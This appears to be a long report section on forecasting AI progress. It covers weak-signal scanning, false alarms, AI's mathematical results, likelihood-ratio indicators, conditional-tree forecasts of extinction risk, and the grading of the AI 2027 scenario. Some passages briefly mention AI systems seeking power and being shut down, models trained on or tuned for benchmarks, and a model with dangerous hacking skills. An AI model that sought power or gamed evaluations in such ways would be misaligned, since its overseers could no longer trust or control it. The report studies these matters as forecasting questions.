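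Griol-Barres and colleagues applied the method to about 44,000 scientific papers, 1,800 newspaper articles and 49,000 tweets on artificial intelligence. It picked out 92 words, including "brain", "animal", "making", "future" and "well". For solar panels, it picked out 134, including "zinc", "wheel" and "Ahmed". Adding neighbouring words gave more meaningful phrases, such as "artificial brain" and "clinical clustering", but experts still had to decide whether any mattered.

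### How well the method has been tested

Few researchers have checked whether the flagged words predict anything. Griol-Barres and colleagues object that Yoon validated the method on the same documents the signals came from, which was bound to confirm it. They did not test their own results against later events either.

Bzhalava, Kaivo-oja and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying entrepreneurial discovery processes with weak and strong technology signals*, did use later data. They took the fastest-growing 30% of words in European patent abstracts from 2000 to 2009, and called the rarer ones weak signals and the more common ones strong signals. They then matched the words to 366,392 patents from 2010 to 2018. (Their paper prints the time weight as 0.5, which would give the first of ten years a weight of −3.5, so this is presumably a misprint for 0.05.)

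Patents linked to weak signals received an average of 1.665 citations within five years, compared with 1.486 for patents linked to strong signals. They were also slightly more likely to be among the most cited 1% of patents (0.9% against 0.7%). With so many patents, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the published figures imply that the type of signal explains only about 0.01% of the variation in citations.

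Even this small difference may mainly reflect different citation rates in chemistry and mobile technology rather than early signals. More than half of the weak-signal patents belong to one group, labelled "sustainability", whose keywords are mostly chemical terms but also include "pepper", "red" and "stirring". About two-thirds of the strong-signal patents matched the single word "mobile". The researchers also left out patents that matched no flagged word, so the result does not show whether flagging helps. A planner can reasonably use keyword maps to find things to read, but not to rank technologies.

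### False alarms

Even a fairly accurate method produces mostly false alarms when important items are rare. Suppose a team scans 1,000 items, of which 10 matter. Its method catches 8 of those 10 but also flags 99 of the other 990.

| | Matter | Do not matter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 891 | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 8 of the 107 flagged items are real, or about 7%, so it would be a mistake to treat each flag as probably true. The method is still useful. If each item takes half an hour to investigate, the team spends about 54 hours on the flagged items instead of 500 hours on all of them, and finds most of the real ones.

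Catching all ten important items would barely raise the share of flags that are real, to 10 of 109. Cutting the rate of false flags from 10% to 1% instead would raise it to 8 of 18. The team could also check every flagged item a second time. If the second check is as accurate as the first and makes independent mistakes, about 6 of the 16 items still flagged will be real, but the team will have missed the other 4 important items.

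A similar difficulty arises in mathematics, where a website may list a problem as open when it already has a solution. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that Aletheia, a research agent from Google DeepMind, worked through 700 Erdős problems listed as open. It solved four by itself and helped to show that nine others had solutions in obscure papers, so those nine were not new discoveries. *From Solvers to Research* adds that 13 out of 700 is not a success rate, partly because nobody had checked that all 700 problems were open.

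### Hindsight

Once an event has happened, people tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Before President Nixon visited Beijing and Moscow in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes. Afterwards, when students believed an outcome had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had.

Lists of missed warnings often have this fault. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Make Sense of Weak Signals* asks why so many clever people missed the collapse of the subprime mortgage market despite many danger signals as early as 2001. But the collapse came about six years later, and a bank that had stopped lending in 2001 would have had to explain several years of lost profits. To judge how useful the signals were, one would also need to count similar warnings that came to nothing.

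The dated record in the scanning procedure guards against this because it shows what people thought each item implied before they knew the outcome, and it includes the items that led nowhere.

### From competition medals to the Riemann hypothesis

AI's progress in mathematics is a good case for testing early signals, because the events have dates and several people wrote down what they expected. The table lists the main steps, mostly from *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026), with a judgement of what it was reasonable to believe after each one.

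| Date | Event | What it justified believing |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Two AI systems reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | AI can write proofs that take gifted students hours |
| January 2026 | AI solves Erdős problem 728 | AI can settle minor open questions with known methods |
| February 2026 | AI proves about half of ten unpublished results | AI can do parts of current research |
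| May 2026 | AI disproves Erdős's unit-distance conjecture | AI can produce work fit for a leading journal |
| July 2026 | AI disproves the Jacobian conjecture | AI can find examples that people missed for decades |
| September 2026 | AI solves the Navier–Stokes problem, with an outside force on the fluid | AI can complete very long proofs of famous problems |
| October 2026 | OpenAI releases 722 manuscripts | The major results are not isolated |
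| November 2026 | AI proves the Riemann hypothesis | Fame and age no longer show that a problem is beyond AI |

The Olympiad medals justified only a modest change in expectations about research. Daniel Litt, a University of Toronto mathematician quoted in Willison (2025), pointed out that contestants average an hour and a half per problem, while good research takes months or years. Litt thought the remaining obstacles might soon be overcome but warned against reading too much into recent progress.

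The signals of the next six months were ambiguous. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke describe work with GPT-5 on Erdős's problems, some of which turned out to have published solutions already. At the end of October 2025, the Erdős problems website listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* covered a mathematician's report that GPT-5 had solved a problem unaided. The solution still awaited peer review.

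In January 2026, AI also solved Erdős problem 397, but the problem had already appeared as a question in a 2012 Chinese selection test. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), problem 728 was the first Erdős problem recognised as solved by AI alone, with no earlier solution found. The website's wording of that problem was vague, so people first had to work out what Erdős meant.

The First Proof test in February removed much of this doubt. Eleven mathematicians released ten small results from their own current research. Expert reviewers judged about five of OpenAI's proofs correct, and most assessors accepted six of Aletheia's. The AI systems could not have copied published answers, and the mathematicians, not the AI companies, had chosen the problems. For someone scanning for advances at the time, this was probably the most informative early step, although it drew much less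 attention than the later proofs.

Litt publicly changed his mind that month. In March 2025 he had offered 3 to 1 odds that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers as good as the best few of 2025, unaided and at a similar cost to human experts. This implies he gave AI at most a 25% chance. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I now expect to lose this bet." He said this three months before the unit-distance result and nine months before the Riemann proof, so it is one of the clearest advance statements on record. But it was about the general level of AI's work by 2030, not any particular problem.

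The unit-distance result confirmed the trend. Nine mathematicians checked and explained the argument, and within days Anthropic reported that its own model had independently found a slightly weaker version. Since two companies' models could now do such work, the first result was unlikely to be luck.

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was a single formula that others could check quickly, so it was still reasonable to doubt that AI could manage long proofs. Fortune's report on the result cited the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's view that AI could not yet construct a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tend to fill gaps with plausible nonsense. Less than two months later, AI overcame that obstacle in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which came with about 230,000 lines of computer-checked code.

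Announcements alone made AI look more reliable than it was, because companies rarely publicise failures. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) corrected for this in September by choosing 68 open problems in advance and allowing $300 for each attempt. Only the newest model solved any, with a success rate of 3%, and 63 of the problems remain open. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts likewise came from about 4,000 attempted problems, and about half were unverified on release. By autumn, the evidence suggested that AI would solve more of the famous open problems, but gave little indication of which ones.

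Forecasters did not expect the next Millennium Prize Problem to be solved so soon. In November 2025, 230 people on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 38% chance that AI would solve the next one, but their forecast did not include a date (isinlor, 2020, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*). In June 2026, the median answer to Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035, though only 17 people had answered and the question required publication in a peer-reviewed journal. After the Navier–Stokes proof, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another by the end of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

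In hindsight, it is easy to find earlier steps toward the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) mentions that a Claude model had already proved this for more than two-thirds of the zeros, and in October OpenAI's model proved a weaker version called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. But Norman Levinson had proved in 1974 that more than a third of the zeros lie on the line, and half a century passed without a full proof. In the Hindustan Times article *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating called the October result a "colossal shock" and the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking". Even a specialist who knew of the October result did not expect the full proof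 six weeks later.

The research council could not have predicted the Riemann proof from these signals, but it did not need to predict the proof to start preparing. It had reached level 1 on Ansoff's scale by July 2025 and level 2 by February 2026. It could then have begun listing the grants that paid mainly for solving well-defined problems. After the unit-distance result in May, it could have made new grants easier to redirect. Both steps would have been cheap, and sensible even if the Riemann hypothesis had remained unproved until 2050.

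## Choosing indicators and weighing what they show

After a year of scanning, the labour ministry might have two hundred reports about AI and programming jobs. It cannot follow up all of them every month, so it has to choose a few indicators, which are quantities or events it tracks to help tell its paths apart.

### What makes a good indicator

A good indicator meets four conditions:

- It differs between the paths. AI's scores on programming tests would be the same on the Fast and Contested paths, which differ only in the public's response. Union membership among programmers might separate them.
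- It changes early enough to leave time to act. On the Fast path, the large fall in software jobs comes after the ministry has to begin its retraining scheme.
- Someone can measure it the same way each time.
- It is hard to game, meaning that nobody can easily change the indicator without changing what it stands for. A company could raise the share of its code that AI writes just by letting AI write longer programs.

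Few indicators meet all four criteria. Job losses are hard to fake but come late. Test scores rise early, but companies can train their models for the test. A planner therefore needs several indicators with different weaknesses.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how well a sign separates two paths. It is the probability of seeing the sign on one path divided by the probability of seeing it on the other, and it changes the odds by simple multiplication:

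> new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the ministry sets the Contested path aside and gives the Fast path a 20% chance and the Slow path 80%. It watches for an independent report, published by the end of 2027, that AI can complete half of a set of month-long software projects. It puts the chance of such a report at 60% on the Fast path and 20% on the Slow path, so the report is three times as likely on the Fast path. Seeing the report would therefore triple the odds of the Fast path from 1:4 to 3:4, raising its probability from 20% to 43%.

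Counting possible futures gives the same answer. Of 1,000 futures, 200 are fast and 800 are slow. The report appears in 120 of the fast ones and 160 of the slow ones, so 120 of the 280 futures with a report are fast. The slow path remains more likely because it was four times as likely as the fast one before the report.

The absence of a report is also evidence. If none appeared, 80 fast worlds and 640 slow ones would remain, and the chance of the Fast path would fall to 11%.

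Suppose large software firms also cut their hiring of junior programmers by a third, which the ministry again expects in 60% of fast worlds and 20% of slow ones. If the cuts are independent of the report on each path, they triple the odds again, to 9 to 4, or 69%. But managers may have cut hiring because they read the report. If the report always led to cuts on both paths, the cuts would add nothing and the probability would stay at 43%. If cuts followed the report in 80% of fast worlds and 60% of slow ones, the ratio would be 1.33 and the probability 50%. The ministry should therefore estimate how likely each new sign was on each path, given the signs it has already counted.

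### Conditional trees

A sign with a high ratio is of little use if it almost never appears. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a way to find signs that are both likely and informative enough to be worth tracking. In the end state it used, AI causes the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person estimated the chance of this outcome, then named earlier events that would change the estimate, often one each for 2030, 2050 and 2070. These events form the branches of a "conditional tree". Staff turned the answers into 75 precise questions and cut them to a shortlist. Eight sceptical superforecasters and 11 worried experts then estimated how likely the shortlisted events were and how likely extinction would be if they happened. Each expert rated only some of the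 events.

McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by the share of a person's uncertainty that the answer would remove on average. For an outcome with probability p, the uncertainty is:

> H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is 0 for a certainty and 1 for an even chance. The ministry gives fast development a 20% chance, so its entropy is 0.72. Seeing the report would raise the chance to 43%, which is close to even, and the entropy to 0.99. Not seeing it would lower the entropy to 0.50. The report has a 28% chance of appearing, so the ministry can expect an average entropy of 0.64 after checking for it, 12% less than before. A sign that appears in 3% of fast scenarios and 0.1% of slow ones has a much higher likelihood ratio, 30, but checking for it would reduce entropy by only 1.5% on average.

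The table gives the average scores for some of the questions.

| Event | Sceptical superforecasters | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response does little to reduce the risk | 6.3% | Not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
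| By 2050, developers shut down a costly AI system after it seeks power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| By 2070, no AI system is both highly capable and demonstrably aligned | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| By 2030, AI buys over $1 million of goods or services a year by itself | 0.02% | 1.0% |

One person accounts for most of the superforecasters' 3.6% average for the second event. That forecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance but said it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. The event therefore accounted for half of the total risk this person saw (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%), and learning whether it would happen would remove 25% of their uncertainty. The other seven averaged about 0.5%. One of them thought the event would lower the risk, which makes sense if a shocking event leads people to act.

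The question about aligned AI shows how a compound indicator can mislead. If no system is both capable and aligned by 2070, either someone has built a dangerous AI or nobody has built a very capable one. Given this outcome, experts on average raised their estimates of extinction risk by half, while superforecasters lowered theirs by a fifth. Separate indicators for capability and alignment would have avoided the ambiguity.

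The researchers also compared their questions with popular ones from forecasting websites. Their questions about 2030 were nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the popular ones. Popular questions about AI films and chess scored almost zero, so the number of people forecasting an event is a poor guide to its value as an indicator.

But the experts found even the best near-term questions only weakly informative. Questions about 2030 reduced the experts' uncertainty by 0.6% on average, compared with 5.9% for questions about later dates. Planners will probably learn more by using early indicators to tell the next stages apart than by using them to predict a distant end state.

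These rankings are tentative, because the differences between individual questions were not statistically significant and some forecasters struggled to give consistent answers. The superforecasters were at least familiar with the opposing view from a long exchange with worried experts, which *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes.

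The method also depends on asking the right people. Five colleagues who knew the experts' views tried to guess which questions the experts would value. They ranked the question about AI buying goods in the bottom half, but the experts ranked it second among the questions for 2030.

Separate scores cannot show how much two questions overlap, so the researchers asked seven superforecasters about all 16 combinations of outcomes for four leading questions. Their average estimate of the risk would rise to 10.7 times its current level if all four events happened and fall to 0.3 times that level if none did. A planner with four indicators could run the same exercise in an afternoon.

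### RAND's indicators

Sarma and colleagues rate six signals about AI by robustness, meaning how consistent and independent each one is. They rate computing power, investment and the shift towards earlier forecasts high, the scaling laws medium, and specific dates and economic forecasts low.

Even a robust signal may do little to distinguish between paths. If investment stays high in 95% of cases on the Fast path and 90% of cases on slow paths, seeing it raises the probability of the Fast path only from 20% to 21%. Experts have also moved their forecasts earlier partly because they have seen new test results, so a planner who counts both the results and the new dates counts some evidence twice.

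The other set contains five areas to monitor, intended for regular assessment rather than as automatic triggers. The indicators compare roughly as follows on the four conditions above.

| Indicator | Differs between paths | Moves early | Measurable | Hard to game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on tests of unfamiliar reasoning | A little | Yes | Until scores near the maximum | No |
| Share of AI research that AI does | A lot | Yes | Mainly inside AI companies | Partly |
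| Productivity and depth of adoption | A lot | No | After a delay | Mostly |
| Cost of training runs, and the gains they bring | Costs a little, gains a lot | Yes | Partly | Mostly |
| Skills that matter for national security | A lot for security, a little for jobs | Yes | By agencies that may keep results secret | Partly |

The RAND report's assessment of AI on reasoning tests was already out of date when the report came out. Its table of indicators puts AI well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2, a set of novel puzzles, but an earlier chapter gives scores of about 85% and 70% for two models in February 2026.

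The automation of AI research is the most promising of the five, because it changes early and could speed up everything else. Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies record how many experiments AI agents run, how long they last, how often they fail and what kinds of problems staff delegate. Companies could keep these figures private for now but use a standard format, so that regulators could compare them later. The share of code that AI writes is less useful, since it was already high by 2026 and has little room to rise.

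### Three indicators of full coding automation

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 update compares three indicators of one milestone, the "Automated Coder". AI reaches this milestone when the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the discussion of *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), one of the forecasters had already named all three indicators as evidence that could change the forecast.

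The project originally chose the time horizon as its indicator. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the project calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Outsiders can measure it, but nobody knows what length of task corresponds to the milestone, or whether any finite length does. The earlier estimate put tasks that take a working month nine months away. On the same trend, tasks that take a working year (2,000 hours) would be 22 months away, and tasks that take ten working years would be 34 months away. People also disagree about whether the growth will speed up.

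Revenue is harder to game, since customers have to pay. The leading company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, which was rising by about 15 points a year. The project expects revenue to grow more slowly, by a factor of five to seven a year. A hundredfold rise would take 2 years at tenfold a year and 2.9 years at fivefold. But the revenue that would mark the milestone is a guess, and revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to customers.

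Coding speed-up, which the project now weights most heavily, is how much faster AI makes a company's software engineers. A speed-up of 2 means they do two months' work in one. The value that corresponds to the milestone is less uncertain for this indicator. Kokotajlo estimates it at 20, and the project's full model gives 32.

A speed-up of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the project's simple model assumes that the excess over 1 doubles at a steady rate. The time needed is:

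> t = D × log₂((target − 1) / (start − 1))

D is the doubling time, which Kokotajlo puts at 5 months. From a speed-up of 2, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

| Starting speed-up | Evidence | Months to a speed-up of 20 | Date, counted from August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Top of the range in a METR study | 33 | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 | May 2028 |
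| 4 | Survey of Anthropic staff, April 2026 | 13 | September 2027 |

The starting value affects the milestone's date more than the target does. Raising the target from 20 to 32 adds less than four months, but starting from 1.04, the bottom of METR's range, would delay the milestone until 2030. METR thinks its range is too low, because people who found AI useful were less likely to join the study. Anthropic's staff may have estimated too high out of enthusiasm for their own product.

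The doubling time is uncertain too. The figure in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 in September 2025 to 4 in April 2026, so its excess over 1 grew twelvefold in seven months, doubling about every two months. Kokotajlo used a longer doubling time, partly because the model in the later survey was unusually good for its date and partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

The surveys are also hard to compare. The 1.25 figure is a median among some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4 is a geometric mean. If the true figure in September had been 1.5, the doubling time would have been 2.7 months. The model cannot use the result of METR's randomised trial of early 2025 as a starting point, because experienced developers in that trial were 19% slower with AI, as Sarma and colleagues note.

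Kokotajlo reasonably took some confidence from the similar dates that all three methods gave, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The same people chose the parameters for every method, and someone who already expects the milestone in 2028 may find values that lead to that date the most natural. The project admits that this could have happened unconsciously. Its forecasters mostly avoided looking at results while choosing parameters, but Lifland saw the simple model's output before setting the speed-up parameters. The methods also feed into one larger model, so a mistake in its projection of computing power would shift all three dates together.

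Suppose each method is typically wrong by 18 months. If their errors are independent, the average of the three dates is typically wrong by about 10 months (18 ÷ √3). If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, the average is typically wrong by about 16 months, hardly better than one method. The project could get more from the comparison by asking a different group to set the parameters for each method and keeping the results hidden until every group had finished.

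### When benchmarks wear out

Benchmarks cost little to run and produce a number for every new model, but they quickly become less useful as indicators because scores approach the maximum. When researchers introduced the MMLU exam in 2020, GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023, and according to Sarma and colleagues, many later models have clustered in the high 80s. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows a faster rise on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, where AI went from about 60% of the human baseline to nearly 100% in one year.

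High scores can also come from practice on the test. Sarma and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options in MMLU 57% of the time, which suggests it had seen the questions in training. Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 for conversation and submitted it to a leaderboard where people vote for the better answer, but the public version was quite different. OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who wrote them did not know this. A planner should therefore check who paid for a test, who could see the answers and who ran it.

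Some test questions are faulty. Stanford HAI reports rates of faulty questions from 2% on one mathematics test to 42% on another. Its chart labels these figures "precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turned out to be faulty, so the rate for the whole test is probably much lower. Even a few faulty questions matter near the top of the scale, where the best models differ by only a point or two.

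Benchmark points, like the OECD's levels, may not be evenly spaced. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which each degree is the same amount of heating. So a benchmark can rank models fairly well but still not show whether progress has sped up.

The time horizon partly avoids this problem by using human working time as a common scale, so researchers can compare results from different tests. But the tests have to keep getting longer as AI improves. Timing three engineers on each of 20 month-long projects would take 60 months of skilled work, which costs $900,000 at $15,000 a month. Even if all the engineers worked at once, hiring, timing and marking could easily take four months, and at the recent pace AI's time horizon would have doubled by then.

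Evaluators can make a test useful for longer by keeping its questions secret and replacing them often. When they change a test, they should run the old and new versions on the same models, so that planners can tell whether a change in scores comes from the AI or from the test. Planners can also rely less on tests by tracking what people do with AI.

### A short list for the ministry

The ministry might choose three indicators to check at the end of 2027. The invented percentages below show how likely each result would be on each path. The ministry's Fast and Contested paths were originally identical until 2029, so it has added an earlier difference in union membership.

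| Result by the end of 2027 | Fast | Slow | Contested |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI completes at least 10 of 20 secret month-long software projects | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| In a randomised trial at several firms, programmers work at least twice as fast with AI | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Union membership among programmers has risen by a quarter | 20% | 15% | 50% |

The test and the trial both separate Fast from Slow, but their evidence overlaps, because a model that can complete month-long projects will probably also speed up programmers. The ministry should estimate how likely the trial result is given a good test result, and use that figure when both occur. Only union membership helps to separate Fast from Contested, with a ratio of 2.5 in favour of Contested.

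To guard against hindsight, the ministry should write these percentages down before any results arrive.

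## Comparing events with a scenario and revising it

The ministry's indicators can suggest which path events are following, but events may follow a path closely and still run ahead of its dates or behind them. The ministry can then keep the path and change the dates. The AI Futures Project has done this in public with AI 2027, which it published in April 2025 with many dated predictions. Its method has four steps:

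1. Write a detailed, concrete path.
2. Wait.
3. Check whether events are roughly following the path. If they are, estimate how fast they are moving along it.
4. Speed up or slow down the rest of the path to match.

### The pace multiplier

The third step produces a pace multiplier, which is the speed of actual progress divided by the speed the scenario predicted. At 100% events are on schedule, and at 50% they are moving half as fast. For an event that has already happened, the calculation is:

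> pace multiplier = time the scenario allowed / time the event took

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares OpenAI's valuation with the scenario's forecast. In the scenario, a leading AI company is worth $500 billion by June 2025. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out and $500 billion in October. The scenario allowed two to three months for this growth and OpenAI took about six, so it moved at 33% to 50% of the scenario's pace, depending on the day in June. The project put the figure at 44%, as Eli Lifland mentions in a comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts. A few months later, Lifland judged that valuations were about on schedule. Valuations change mainly when investors buy shares, so they move in jumps, and a single reading is weak evidence of the pace.

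If an event has not happened by its predicted date, the planner can compare the actual gain with the predicted one. The scenario predicted that the best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. The gain was 2.5 points out of a predicted 13, or 19% of the predicted pace. This percentage depends heavily on the starting value. tdko (2025), a member of an online forum, put the record at about 64% when the scenario was published. From that starting value, the gain was 10.5 points out of 21, or 50%.

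### The February 2026 grading

In February 2026 the project concluded that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and that most predictions without numbers were on schedule. The table shows some of the entries.

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Behind |
| OpenAI's annual revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
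| Company valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | 44% |
| Length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time | Central path of the April 2025 model | Slightly longer | 104% |
| How much AI speeds up AI software research | Higher than the authors now believe | No direct measurement | 17% |

The figure of 65% comes from averaging categories. If each prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. The project preferred categories because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly growing on schedule. If those seven had been exactly on schedule, the other eight would have averaged 53% ((15 × 75 − 7 × 100) ÷ 8). The choice is reasonable because the project is less sure about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power than about how much there will be, though the median would also have been defensible.

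The time-horizon entry depends on which version of the prediction is used. The project's original graph contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the pace shown in that graph, but at 104% of the pace in a corrected version from the same model. Readers who used the original graph therefore thought progress was well behind the scenario, when it closely matched the underlying model. Planners should save the numbers behind every graph on the day of publication, so that later graders can tell exactly what was predicted.

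### Stretching the rest of the path

The new date for a later milestone is:

> new date = start + (old date − start) / pace multiplier

AI 2027 places its superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task better and faster than a company's best engineer, in March 2027. That is 23 months after April 2025. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the same progress would take about 31 months (23 ÷ 0.75), moving the milestone to November 2027.

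| Pace | Milestone due at the start of January 2027 | Milestone due in March 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | March 2028 | June 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | March 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | November 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | June 2027 |

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project also used 75%, but estimated that coding would be fully automated by mid-2027. Its calculation, given in a footnote, starts from the beginning of 2027 instead of March and arrives at August 2027. The project does not explain the earlier starting date, but the reason may be that its newer milestone, the Automated Coder, is slightly easier to reach than the superhuman coder.

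Stretching the timeline assumes that whatever slowed the early part will slow the rest equally. In the scenario, AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. But the project also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so its adjusted estimate was mid-2028 to mid-2030. Even this differed from Kokotajlo's own view in February. He expected coding automation later, in 2029, but superintelligence only about a year after it. The early milestones had given little information about how fast the last stage would go.

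If events start late but then proceed at the scenario's speed, as sometimes happens, the planner should add the same delay to every date. For a project that starts eight months late, a March 2027 milestone moves to November 2027, the same date that a 75% pace would give. A milestone due at the end of 2027 would move to August 2028 with the fixed delay, but to December 2028 at the 75% pace. Two checks some months apart can distinguish the two cases, because the gap grows only when the pace is slower.

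### The August 2026 grading

Six months later the project put the pace at 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them. It had also dropped some predictions from the list: the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, because they were old, and the computing budget of the scenario's leading Chinese company, because there was too little data. It now scored AI's effect on research separately for public models and for those that companies keep to themselves.

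Removing the coding benchmark, a clear miss, would tend to raise the average, while removing computing predictions that were mostly on schedule would tend to lower it. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the rise from 65% reflects faster progress. As with a revised benchmark, planners should score the old list again alongside the new one.

The largest error was in a survey measure of public attention to AI, which had not risen as predicted. That error should count in judging the scenario as a whole, but not in calculating the multiplier used to move technical dates, because lower public attention does not slow AI progress.

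The scenario's chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", held up well, but its chapter on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", did not. In the latter, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a high priority. The project found no sign of this by August. Some supporting details were right. For example, the best Chinese models were about seven months behind the American leaders, close to the six months in the scenario. A planner who checked only the size of the gap would have missed that the political event had not happened.

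### Objections to the grading

The authors graded their own predictions. Nobody had directly measured how much AI was speeding up AI research as a whole, so they estimated both the predicted speedup and the actual one. Steve Newman, who writes Second Thoughts, argued that this speedup was the most important part of the forecast because everything dramatic in the scenario follows from it. He added that it had the worst score, 17%.

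Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the low score came mainly from a revised baseline. As an invented example, suppose they believed in April 2025 that AI made research 20% faster, and predicted 50% by the following February, a gain of 30 points. They later decide that the April figure was really 5%, and that it has since risen to 25%. The gain since April is then 20 points, or 67% of the predicted gain. Measured from the old baseline of 20%, the gain is only 5 points, or 17%.

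Their reply shows that 17% is a poor measure of speed, and Newman accepted that correction and edited the article. But the reply does not remove his concern. The project reported that its estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for April, which put events roughly eight months behind on the measure on which the rest of the scenario depends.

Checks by other people partly address the worry about self-grading. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that everything the scenario predicted for August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September, and judged progress to be one month behind. Taking five months instead of four is a pace of 80%. If that pace continued, the March 2027 milestone would be almost six months late.

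Another outsider has tracked 53 predictions from the scenario, with a page of evidence for each. AI agents collect the evidence, and a person approves every status change. After about a year, the count was as follows:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The first three rows add up to 27, or 51% of the total. Leaving out the predictions that are still emerging or untestable would raise the share to 87% (27 of 31). Both figures are less useful than a pace multiplier for revising the scenario's dates, because a prediction that is a week late and one that is a year late can both count as "behind". But the tracker also shows that dangers were arriving earlier than expected while most of the predicted abilities were arriving later, a difference that a single multiplier hides.

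The main example is computer hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software, as a side effect of getting better at coding. Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to the model. In the scenario, the company keeps a model with dangerous hacking skills internal in January 2027. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) treats this as one of several close parallels, and moves FutureSearch's own date for superhuman coders from 2032 to 2031. FutureSearch helped write the scenario's original timeline forecast, although its forecasters were the most cautious of the group.

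Some of its other parallels are loose. In the scenario, the leading AI company sidelines individual employees who sympathise with AI safety. In reality, the US defence secretary labelled the whole of Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused some of the Pentagon's terms, and a judge blocked the designation. Concern for safety becomes a question of loyalty in both cases, but a reader could find a match this loose for many stories. Graders should decide before the event what will count as a match.

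They should also leave out details the writers never thought likely. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals the scenario's AI develops, because any specific guess was likely to be wrong.

### How the authors' own dates moved

The authors revised their personal forecasts several times while grading the scenario. The milestone they forecast also changed, so the table lists it in each row. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI, which is a harder standard to meet than automating coding.

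| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo); superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| January 2026 | Full coding automation | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Full coding automation | Mid-2028 | About mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

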